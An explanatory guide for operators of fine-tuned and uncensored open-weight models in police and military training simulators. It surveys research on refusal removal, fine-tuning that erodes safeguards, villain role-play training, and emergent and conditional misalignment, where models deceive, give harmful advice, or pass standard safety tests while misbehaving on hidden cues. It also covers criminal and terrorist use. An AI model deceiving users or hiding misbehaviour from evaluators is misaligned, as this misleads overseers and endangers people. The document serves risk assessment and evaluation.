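### The rising cost of removing refusals

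When FitzGerald and colleagues removed refusals from EdgeRunner 20B, a military model, its answer rate on the veterans' questions rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its scores on other military tasks fell by 2% on average. The 2% is a relative change, so a score of 80 would drop to 78.4.

They also made versions with stronger and weaker alterations. The table shows five of them. The last three columns give the percentage change in scores from the original model.

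| Veterans' questions answered (%) | Military tasks | General tasks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (original) | – | – | – |
| 39.2 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −7.6 |
| 69.5 | −2.0 | −2.3 | −13.0 |
| 88.2 | −7.1 | −3.8 | −15.8 |
| 93.1 | −14.3 | −5.6 | −17.3 |
| 82.7 | −34.2 | −10.3 | −21.8 |

Removing most of the refusals barely reduced military skill, but going from 69.5% to 93.1% reduced it substantially. The most heavily altered version in the table was worse at everything and also answered fewer questions. An operator who insists on zero refusals could therefore end up with a much less capable model than one who accepts a few.

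The losses were also uneven, which the averages don't show. In a version that answered 79.6% of the veterans' questions, the score on one test for combat medics barely changed, while the score on another about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16.2%. The researchers read the failed answers and found that the reasoning was as long as usual but wrong more often, so an instructor skimming the replies might not notice the difference.

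Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, fell even when the other scores stayed steady. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found the same pattern in a model for court work. After refusal removal, most of the standard scores moved by no more than a point, but TruthfulQA fell by 7.1. The change helped with the court work by reducing the share of summaries that toned down their source from 12.3% to 3.7%, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. That rate reached 82.5% in a ready-made uncensored version of the same base model.

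Truthfulness matters when a model assesses trainees, even if it seems unimportant when the model plays a lying suspect. In the Montpellier suicide-prevention trainer, the same model played the patient and then assessed the trainee. An uncensored model in both roles could be a franker patient but a less reliable assessor. It would be safer to use the altered model only for the character and an unaltered one for the assessment.

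Ready-made versions can lose more capability than their makers' measurements suggest. FitzGerald and colleagues tested an uncensored Gemma 3 12B that answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions. Its replies to a set of calibration prompts had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.10 from the original's, which indicates a small change, but its general scores fell by 12.3% on average and by 27.8% on very difficult science questions. A version of EdgeRunner 20B with a divergence of 0.11 lost only 0.4% on general tasks. Operators therefore need to test a model on their own tasks even if its divergence on one set of prompts is small.

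### Models that rarely refuse and often break the law

A model can also refuse rarely and have poor judgement even if nobody has removed its refusals. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 tactical scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. Some scenarios put military targets next to protected buildings or civilians. The table shows, in percent, how often six of the models refused, what share of the relevant legal constraints they identified, and how often their decisions complied with the law.

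| Model | Refused | Constraints identified | Decisions that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1 | 90.4 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4 | 78.3 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7 | 30.2 | 38.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5 | 28.7 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |

Qwen3.5-4B refused only one scenario, but more than 60% of its decisions broke the law. Models that identified more legal constraints also complied more often, so Li and colleagues think most violations happened because the model didn't notice that a legal limit applied. Even a model playing an enemy commander who is supposed to commit war crimes has to recognise the rules, or the character can't break them deliberately at moments that test the trainees.

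The large and small models compared here also differ in age, training and maker, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning or of removing refusals. Three of the tested models also did the scoring, using checklists from military lawyers. That could have affected the order at the top, but it hardly explains a gap of more than 50 points. Li and colleagues also report severe losses when they compressed small models to 4 bits, so an operator should test the compressed version it will run.

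### How harmless training weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the operator means to keep them. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on ordinary, harmless questions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful replies. One likely reason is that fine-tuning rewards a model only for predicting the new examples, not for declining dangerous requests, so it can partly undo earlier safety training.

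Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how much the effect of fine-tuning on safety varies between training runs. They fine-tuned two small models on two general-purpose datasets, five times each, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models fulfil more of these requests in every case, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through one dataset, Llama 3.2 1B fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. A team that trained only one copy would not know how much its result depended on the seed.

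When the same researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, harmful compliance rose much less. This suggests that unfamiliar material causes most of the increase, rather than the fine-tuning process itself. Transcripts of furious drivers are very unlike a chat model's usual replies, so the operator of a police simulator has good reason to expect the fine-tuned model to comply with more harmful requests.

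Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. EdgeRunner 20B, for example, kept refusing after its military training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a model became more or less safe could depend on the test. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful replies than the original model on one set of unsafe prompts and more on another.

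They also found that a safety classifier can mistake incoherent replies for harmful ones. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen 3 4B appeared to give harmful replies to 48.7% of unsafe prompts, up from 27.0%. Many of these replies were incoherent, often a single letter, because the model had learned to answer everything as if it were a multiple-choice question. The classifier often labelled them unsafe, although they showed only that the model had become less useful. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the replies before trusting the score.

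### Learning to play a villain

Fine-tuning for role-play seems to carry more risk than training on mathematics. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 versions of Llama 3 8B, each on a different character. The models' average role-play score rose from 19.6 to 27.3, but they refused only 74.8% of harmful requests, down from 98.5%. More villainous characters caused larger drops in refusals. Friendly characters also carried some risk. The Po of the title is the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, whose playful manner the model used to justify harmful acts.

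*The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead varied the amount of villainous dialogue. It raised the share of training data from 21 villains, drawn from the same collection of 95 characters, from 0 to 50%. As the share rose, the model's role knowledge and style imitation improved, while its scores on tests of offensiveness and bias steadily fell. Those tests were multiple-choice, so they may not reflect how the model behaves in conversation. A simulator trained mostly on hostile suspects could also exceed the 50% maximum tested.

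Better training methods can avoid part of this loss. Zhao and colleagues looked for training examples that made a model more likely to behave unsafely, and kept its responses to those examples close to the original model's. Across ten characters, the resulting Llama models refused 92.5% of harmful requests, compared with 76.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and their role-play scores were about the same. So the amount of safety lost for a given level of role-play performance isn't fixed. But the role-play scores mostly measured overlap with the wording of reference answers, so it's unclear whether instructors would find the safer characters equally convincing.

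Training a model on kind conversations doesn't ensure that it stays safe. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four models to be warm and supportive. A standard collection of empathetic conversations raised the success rate of harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 7B from 40% to 75%. Conversations with disagreeable users lowered it to 36%. When they rewrote another collection so that difficult users received warm, de-escalating replies, all four models became safer than before training.

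Cheung and Yang trained their models to give the calm replies in conversations between difficult people and calm ones. Police trainers have plenty of such conversations, but a driver simulator would be trained to produce the difficult person's half, so the benefit may disappear or even reverse. The method suits a model that plays the officer or coaches the recruit much better.

### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

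Besides refusing less often, a fine-tuned model can begin to volunteer harmful advice or deceive people who ask it ordinary questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when it follows training on a narrow, unrelated task. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, and it then gave some users harmful advice, such as to electrocute themselves.

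The broadest recent comparison is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets meant to cause the effect, and tested eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of the training. They measured each change as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of misbehaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, half of the largest possible rise.

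The average change was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.001 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Larger models were not consistently safer. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so part of its result may reflect reduced ability. For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models hardly changed. The content of the replies therefore matters more than the subject, so an operator whose examples show decent behaviour has less reason to worry than one whose examples are full of threats and lies.

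A single score can hide misbehaviour. Most researchers use a short list of open-ended questions and report the share of bad answers. By that measure, training on insecure code or on one set of faulty mathematics caused no misbehaviour on average across the eight models. More detailed tests found more discrimination after training on the code and more deception after training on the mathematics. Deception increased in every model, including Gemma 4 31B, which barely changed overall.

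Training a model on a malicious character may have wider effects than training it on bad advice. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model with an "evil" personality answer everyday questions, such as ones about health, and fine-tuned two open-weight models on its answers. The fine-tuned models were also malicious on other subjects, but their general knowledge scores hardly changed, so an operator that tested only knowledge would miss the problem.

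Unlike in this experiment, the prompt for a simulated suspect tells the model that it is playing a part, and some evidence suggests that such framing helps. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. According to the paper, harmful training strengthens a persona already present in the model. Blocking the persona's pattern of internal activity during fine-tuning cut the rate of misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero.

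*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies for misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and using instructions during training that account for the bad behaviour. Each could make a model look safe in standard tests while it still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. In a simulator, the cues could be the exercise's own instructions, which the model sees in every session. An operator should therefore test the model both with and without those instructions.

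Repairing one trait may not fix the others. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty then raised its score on an honesty test above the original model's, but 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned.

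Some of this spread may become predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned five models and found that the strength of an unsafe persona within the training subject often predicted its strength elsewhere. The relationship varied with which layers the training changed. An operator could treat a very strong persona as a warning, but would still have to measure how the model behaves outside the role.

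### Before-and-after checks

The operator needs the original model as a baseline, because a bad score may reflect a weakness that was there from the start. An operator using a removable adapter already has that baseline, but one using an uncensored download has to find the exact model it came from.

| Check | How to run it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identical conditions | Give both versions exactly the same formatted text, with the same compression and settings | Faulty files that look like changes in the model |
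| Harmful requests | Use two different test sets, in and out of character, and count refusals and harmful replies separately | Weakened safeguards |
| Coherence | Have people read a sample of the replies, including ones the classifier marked unsafe | Nonsense that a classifier mistakes for harm |
| Evenly balanced choices | Set decisions with no clearly right answer and nothing to refuse | A shift in optimism, caution or appetite for risk |
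| Knowledge and truthfulness | Use questions from the operator's field and a test of common misconceptions | Lost ability, even where the average looks stable |
| Legal and professional limits | Include scenarios in which the most effective action breaks a rule | A failure to notice the rule |
| Ordinary conversation | Ask everyday questions and score deception, flattery, bias and abuse separately | Behaviour from the role spreading outside it |
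| Ending the exercise | Have a tester show distress or use the agreed stop signal | A character that carries on regardless |

Operators are most likely to skip the check on balanced choices, since these are unrelated to their reason for altering the model. A war-game designer could write short situations in which attacking and waiting are equally defensible. A clinician could ask the model whether an ambiguous remark calls for a follow-up question. Each version of the model answers every case several times, and the operator compares how often the versions pick each option.

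These tests need many cases. For choices that split about evenly, the rule of thumb from the trial of recruits gives roughly 270 separate cases per version to detect a 12.2-point shift, and about 730 to detect a 7.4-point shift. Repeated attempts at the same case don't count towards these totals. Giving both versions the same cases makes the comparison more precise, so a small academy might manage with fewer. If it does, it should report how large a shift its test could have missed.

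An operator that does its own fine-tuning should train at least three copies with different random seeds and report the worst result along with the average. It should set its limits before seeing any scores. For loss of ability, a reasonable starting point is the rule used by Domingues and colleagues, who flag any drop of more than five percentage points that comes with more misbehaviour, because the two are then hard to tell apart. For harmful requests, a police academy might accept no increase in compliance outside the role, since the driver's temper shouldn't affect how the model answers a question about explosives.

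If a version fails, the operator should undo the changes one at a time, testing the fine-tuned model without refusal removal and then the original model, to find out which change caused the failure. The operator should repeat the checks after any new training data, compression or software update, because each can change the model's behaviour while its name stays the same.

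## Estimating the harm if the model is misused or leaks

The harm a project adds depends on who gets hold of its model or data, and on what they can then do that they couldn't before. A model that answers harmful requests may add little harm, because a criminal may already be able to download something worse. For most simulated suspects and patients, the added harm is probably small. It could be much larger if the operator trains a model on real conversations in which one person manipulates another, since these may teach the model a skill that public models lack.

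### How a project could lead to harm

An insider can use the model for another purpose. If the hostile driver runs on an uncensored model, an instructor could stay after class and ask it about explosives or stalking. No provider monitors the model's use, so only the operator can notice. Few people have this access, and the operator knows who they are.

The model can also leak without anyone stealing it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a joint project with Censys found 175,000 computers worldwide running open-weight models that anyone on the internet could reach. Nearly half let the model use other software, for instance to run code. Some owners may have made their models public deliberately, but an academy that configured its simulator carelessly could do so without realising it.

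If the training data leaks, any transcripts of patients or crime victims in it expose real people, regardless of how the model behaves. Strangers can also train their own model on the data, and the operator cannot undo that by wiping its own server.

Publishing a model deliberately has much the same effect as a leak, but researchers often have good reason to do it, since others need the model and data to repeat a study. They should assume they can't withdraw a model once they've published it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found that other users had repackaged each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times, usually in a compressed form that runs on home computers. One account that had published 936 of these copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but further copies of its models remained elsewhere.

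Finally, a respectable project can make unrestricted models seem normal. The simulated Voat forum ran on a model from the Dolphin family, and 10a Labs found 499 applications that used models from that family, including some hacking tools. A police force or university that uses such a model gives its makers a legitimate customer to point to, and its staff may come to see every refusal as a nuisance. None of the research on uncensored models measures this effect. A single project probably adds very little to it, but the contributions of many projects could add up.

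### What the counts of uncensored models measure

Three research teams have counted uncensored models on Hugging Face. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched model names, tags and descriptions for words that suggest a lack of safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) mapped how models and datasets were derived from one another, then trained an algorithm to find uncensored models by their links to known ones. 10a Labs searched by keyword and used GPT-5 to sort the results.

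| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | September 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Total found | 8,608 repositories | 11,598 models | 12,360 repositories |
| Uncensored models tested | 20 | 84 | None |
| Harmful requests they answered | 80.0% | 69.3% | – |
| Harmful requests ordinary models answered | 19.2% | 23.1% | – |

A repository is a page of files on the platform, usually for one model. The 10a Labs total consists of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 harmful datasets. The three totals overlap, so adding them would count many models more than once.

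10a Labs also cites a compliance rate of 74.1% from the preprint of Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The published article gives 80.0%, which includes partial answers. Both figures describe a small test sample rather than all 8,608 repositories. Sokhansanj published a two-page correction in January 2026, which is worth reading before relying on the article.

The teams also counted different kinds of model as uncensored. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so the total could have included a police simulator with its refusals intact if its description used that word. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safety training. Their most downloaded model, with about 20 million downloads, was the original Mistral 7B, a general-purpose base model. Their figures imply that ten models, several of them similar general-purpose ones, received nearly half of all the downloads.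 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement.

The supply of models with refusals removed is growing. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original models a month before an automated tool for removing refusals appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

None of this shows how much harm the models do. One person may account for many downloads, for example by running a model on a fresh cloud machine each day. Sokhansanj's repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Users may also want an uncensored model for fiction, security research or a police exercise. Because the models run on private computers, nobody can count the harmful requests, let alone the crimes that would not have happened without the models.

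### Evidence from cybercrime

To get closer to actual use, Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools, the code-sharing site GitHub and three underground forums for services built on the models. They identified the models behind the websites from settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic, and two security professionals reviewed the GitHub projects by hand.

| Source | Uses of uncensored models found | What Lin and colleagues classed as malicious |
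|---|---|---|
| AI tool directories | 52 web applications | 43 applications |
| GitHub | 229 applications | 14 applications |
| Underground forums | 32 listings | Listings for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking |

The paper's summary mentions hundreds of malicious applications, but the table's first two rows add up to only 57. Most of these offered erotic role-play or stories, which Lin and colleagues count as cybercrime. Some of that material involved the sexual abuse of children, a serious crime in many countries, but erotic fiction about adults is often legal. Ten of the websites offered help with hacking or malicious code. Most of the GitHub applications had harmless purposes, such as processing documents or running a voice assistant.

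The forum evidence is limited but more directly tied to crime. Twenty of the 32 listings promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a local alternative to paid criminal chatbots. This shows that criminals know about uncensored models and recommend them to one another, but not how many frauds or break-ins followed.

10a Labs reported that 411 of 1,643 GitHub projects (25%) were malicious, compared with 6% for Lin and colleagues. It searched later and more widely, and used an AI classifier to judge each project's purpose. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) in total, an average of seven each. Most have attracted little visible interest, although even one committed user can do damage with a criminal tool.

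10a Labs found that the makers of the hacking tools mostly took an existing uncensored model and supplied the malicious purpose through instructions and ordinary software, without training the model further. This is its most useful finding for an operator, because it means those makers didn't need a police academy's private model.

### Tests of help for terrorists

Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a British nonprofit that works against terrorist use of the internet, launched a benchmark in July 2026 to test whether AI models would help someone prepare an attack. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each test was a single request with no follow-up, and the requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed.

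The models refused 57% of the requests and answered another 15% after warning the user. About a third of all replies gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. For the same technical content, compliance ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the stated purpose. Two models with their safety training removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

To estimate what the models added, the testers compared their answers with the results of automated web searches for the same information. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches found. Only two of the 27 had lost their safety training, so at least thirteen of those fifteen were ordinary models. These results count against assuming that dangerous help comes only from uncensored models.

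A later round covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A single complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail a model, so a failing model may have refused nearly everything else. Neither round measured whether anyone could have carried out an attack with the answers.

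Tech Against Terrorism tracks more than 30 public cases involving AI, but the count isn't limited to uncensored local models, and a list of cases cannot show which attacks would have failed without AI. NPR reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research an attack on a building, though this might be an empty boast.

Other researchers expect AI to change terrorism gradually. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and that propaganda and recruitment will be among the areas most affected. In a Hudson Institute study of Islamic State's use of new technology, Broekaert and Clarke argue that AI makes the more likely scenarios only moderately worse, but that small gains in efficiency can add up.

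An uncensored model on a laptop is now cheap and simple, and no provider can cut off its user. This makes it less reassuring that, as sceptics often point out, terrorists prefer cheap, simple and reliable tools to advanced ones. Tech Against Terrorism calls for action where people distribute and evaluate open models, including tests by developers before release, but it doesn't want a ban.

### The marginal-risk argument

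Marginal risk is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with other tools. An operator can defend an uncensored simulator by arguing that it adds almost no marginal risk. Thousands of uncensored models are free to download, so someone who wants one has no reason to steal one from a police academy.

Uncensored models are already publicly available. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the platform hosted more than 6,500 of them in July. Hugging Face had removed one marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained, despite questions about how they fit its content policy. If an academy downloads one of these models and uses it unchanged, leaking it would give the public nothing new.

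The conclusion only follows if the operator's model does nothing harmful better than the public ones do. For crimes that work through conversation, such as fraud, grooming or recruitment, the extra number of victims is

A₁p₁ − A₀p₀

where A is the number of people whom offenders approach and p is the share who fall for the approach. The subscript 1 stands for offenders who have the operator's model, and 0 for the same offenders using the best alternative. A general uncensored model can already hold many conversations at once, so A would often be about the same in both cases. The operator's model then matters mainly if it raises p.

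Specialised training data could increase the harm from a leak. In the comparisons of realism, small models trained on real conversations played civilians and depressed patients more convincingly than larger models working from prompts. A model trained on the messages of successful fraudsters might become a more convincing fraudster. If an operator says its private data makes a simulated manipulator far better than any public model, it can't also claim that a leak would add nothing. This problem doesn't arise for the simulated hostile driver, because a stranger's convincing imitation of an angry motorist harms no one.

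Some evidence suggests that offenders value specialised models. On the websites that Lin and colleagues studied, the developers of 85% of the malicious services had chosen a model whose stated strengths matched the service. However, most of those services were erotic role-play, and the matching models were already public. The finding therefore also supports the claim that substitutes are plentiful.

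A chatbot called HitlerGPT is a more specific example. Its maker fine-tuned a very small open-weight model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. Lin and colleagues gave it 192 hateful prompts, and it answered nearly all of them, while two ordinary models refused more than 90%. The researchers didn't report results for the same small model without fine-tuning, so the test can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the base model's lack of safety training. They also didn't test whether the chatbot's replies would persuade anyone.

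The training data can be more dangerous than the model. Suppose a police force trains a model to play a victim of grooming so that investigators can practise interviews. The model learns only the victim's side of the conversation, but the training files also contain the offender's side. Someone who obtained the files could use them to train another model to play the offender, even though the victim model itself might be of little use to an offender. The operator should assess the data separately from the model and keep only the parts that the simulation needs.

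A private simulator is better compared with the strongest uncensored model that people can already download, given a well-written prompt, than with web searches. Tech Against Terrorism compared models with web searches, which is sensible for judging AI in general. Specialists could read replies from the simulator and the uncensored model without knowing which produced them, and judge which would be more useful to an offender. The targets can be fictional, so nobody needs to test the replies on real people.

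The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports judging releases by marginal risk, but notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at the time of release isn't enough, because later fine-tuning can weaken safeguards further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. An operator that claims its model's marginal risk is negligible should be able to say what it compared the model with, and should repeat the comparison after each round of training.

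### A traffic-stop suspect and an extremist recruiter

The harm from misuse or a leak can vary widely, as two projects show. In one, a police academy fine-tunes a small model on public videos to play a hostile driver. In the other, a hypothetical prevention unit fine-tunes an uncensored model on private chats that investigators seized from extremist recruiters, so that youth workers can practise recognising and interrupting recruitment.

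| Question | Traffic-stop suspect | Extremist recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a public substitute? | Yes; other models can play the part, and the videos are online | Only partly; public models can write propaganda, but may be worse at winning someone's trust |
| Does the training data add skill? | Yes, at sounding like a driver, which is of little use to an offender | Possibly, at recruiting people |
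| Who can reach the model? | Recruits during exercises; instructors and technical staff at other times | The same kinds of people, but each copy is worth more to an outsider |
| Would its output work on a real victim? | Hardly ever | Yes, with little or no change |

Judging by the answers about substitutes and victims, the driver model would do little harm if it leaked, since a thief would get only a simulation of a rude motorist. The larger dangers come from the base model and the data. If the academy started from an uncensored model, an insider could ask it about other crimes, although the same person could download that model at home. If the academy later added recordings from its officers' body cameras, a leak could expose the people in them. These risks are reasons to choose a base model that keeps its refusals and to leave private recordings out.

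The recruiter is different because the messages it writes to draw a person in would themselves be the crime outside the simulation. If the trainees find it persuasive, a lonely teenager might too. RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* argues that the threat of lone actors deploying AI agents to spread extremist views is no longer only theoretical. A leaked recruiter would suit such a person. Even unskilled encouragement may be dangerous. A researcher who demonstrated uncensored models told NPR that the more worrying part was how the models egged users on, especially those with no other social connection.

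A small gain in skill matters more as more people gain access to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that someone using a public model recruits 10 of every 1,000 people they approach, and someone using the unit's model recruits 11. An insider who approached 1,000 people with the unit's model would recruit one extra person. If the model leaked and its new users approached 100,000 people, they would recruit 100 extra. For the driver, the extra number stays at zero however widely the model spreads. Nobody has measured the real recruitment rates, and the unit's model might be no better than a public one, in which case a leak would add nothing here either.

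To find that out before using the seized chats, the unit could give a public model a fictional recruiter's profile and ask experienced youth workers whether the result is good enough for the course. If it is, using the seized chats would add risk for no clear benefit. If it isn't, the unit could have the model play the young person being recruited, so that youth workers practise the conversation they will actually have. Those replies would be much less useful to a recruiter, though the chats would still need protection.

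Some courses may need a convincing recruiter, for example to train investigators who work undercover. Who can reach the model then matters most, because a good simulation makes the answers to the other three questions worse. Strict containment can reduce the number of people with access, but it can't make leaked messages harmless. Before training the model, the unit should decide whether it could accept a leak, because it can still choose different data or a different role at that point.

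## Deciding who answers for the model

An operator that leaves a hosted service takes over most of the responsibility for what the model does. Few of the laws written for AI developers will apply to it, because those laws depend on how much computing went into training, and fine-tuning a small model takes very little. Rules on how organisations use AI, ordinary liability law and criminal law are much more likely to apply. These rules differ between countries and several changed in 2026, so an operator needs legal advice on its own project.

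### From Alibaba to the recruit

At least five parties have some responsibility for the simulated driver at the traffic stop, although one organisation may fill two of the roles.

| Party | In the example | What it mainly answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Alibaba | The original model and its documentation |
| Fine-tuner | The academy, or a company it hires | The training data and the changes the training made |
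| Hosting platform | Hugging Face | Its response when someone reports unlawful material |
| Operator | The academy | The choice of model, supervision, security and the recruits' safety |
| Trainee | A recruit | Personal misuse, such as copying the model or using it to plan a crime |

Under the EU's AI Act, the term "provider" includes anyone who develops a model and places it on the market, and anyone who builds an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whoever develops a model and uploads it to a repository is its provider, and the repository's host is not. Alibaba is therefore the provider of Qwen 2.5, even for people who get it from Hugging Face. An academy that turns the model into a simulator may be the provider of that system. It is also the deployer,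 the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system.

The academy could already have been both when its simulator ran on a hosted model, so switching may not change its legal status. But the academy does take over security, monitoring and record-keeping. If a recruit later complains about a session, the only logs will be the academy's own, and without them it will struggle to show what happened. Data protection law still applies to recruits' conversations and to any training data about real people.

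### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations.

Someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The Commission's practical indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

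For some dense language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the guidelines offer an estimate that suits Qwen 2.5 3B:

C ≈ 6PD

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads in training. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens for the main training. For the version with 3.1 billion parameters, the original training therefore took about

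6 × (3.1 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ operations,

and a third of that is about 1.1 × 10²³.

The police dataset that Hasan and colleagues built has about 4.7 million tokens. They used 1,350 of its 1,500 encounters for development, trained on 97% of those, and went through them three times, which comes to about 12.3 million tokens. The fine-tuning therefore took about

6 × (3.1 × 10⁹) × (12.3 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations.

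That is nearly 500,000 times below the threshold. Since the parameter count is the same on both sides, reaching the threshold would take 6 trillion tokens instead of 12.3 million, which is more traffic-stop data than any police academy has.

The uncertainties in this estimate don't change the conclusion. The technical report gives the figure of 18 trillion tokens for the whole Qwen 2.5 series, so the 3.1-billion-parameter version might have been trained on fewer. If a fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for a model of this kind, which is still about 145,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning. The training software might also have reprocessed the conversation so far before every civilian reply. That would multiply the fine-tuning compute by roughly 50, to about one ten-thousandth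 of the threshold based on 18 trillion tokens.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider of a general-purpose model, as the Commission intended. Anyone who does become a provider by fine-tuning only has to document the modification and its data.

However, the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its safety changes. Removing a model's refusals can take very little training, yet it made the criminal-court model far more likely to comply with harmful requests. The one-third rule is only an indicator, so a regulator could argue that removing refusals from a very large open-weight model significantly changes its systemic risk, even if it took little computing. That would be much harder to argue for a model the size of Qwen 2.5 3B. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice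 can settle what the Act means.

### Playing the driver and grading the recruit

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, so a small model can fall under them. The list of high-risk uses includes some in education, employment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. A simulated driver who only talks to recruits is not on the list. The law enforcement entries cover uses involving real people and cases, such as assessing someone's risk of offending or the reliability of evidence.

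A simulator that grades recruits is different, because the list covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes in vocational training or workers' performance. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do a preparatory task, but not if they profile people. Automatically scoring how a named recruit behaves under pressure would probably count as profiling. An academy can reduce this legal risk by having an instructor do the marking.

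If the simulator is high-risk, the academy could have duties as both its provider and its deployer. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must assign competent supervisors, keep logs for at least six months and tell employees about the system. Public bodies must usually also assess the effects on fundamental rights.

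The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties and changed others. The main dates for a simulator are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Support for staff's understanding of AI, under wording that the EU softened in July 2026; a ban on inferring emotions at work or in education from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons |
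| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems for making non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in education, employment and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A high-risk simulator in use before December 2027 is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly or, if a public body uses it, until August 2030. The European Union does not specify whether another round of fine-tuning is a significant change. An academy that wants to rely on this delay should keep a dated record of the model, training data and settings it was using.

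A virtual-reality trainer that measures a recruit's stress from voice or facial expressions could already breach the ban on inferring emotions, whichever model plays the driver. The academy would have to show that the measurement served a medical or safety purpose, and giving better feedback would probably not qualify.

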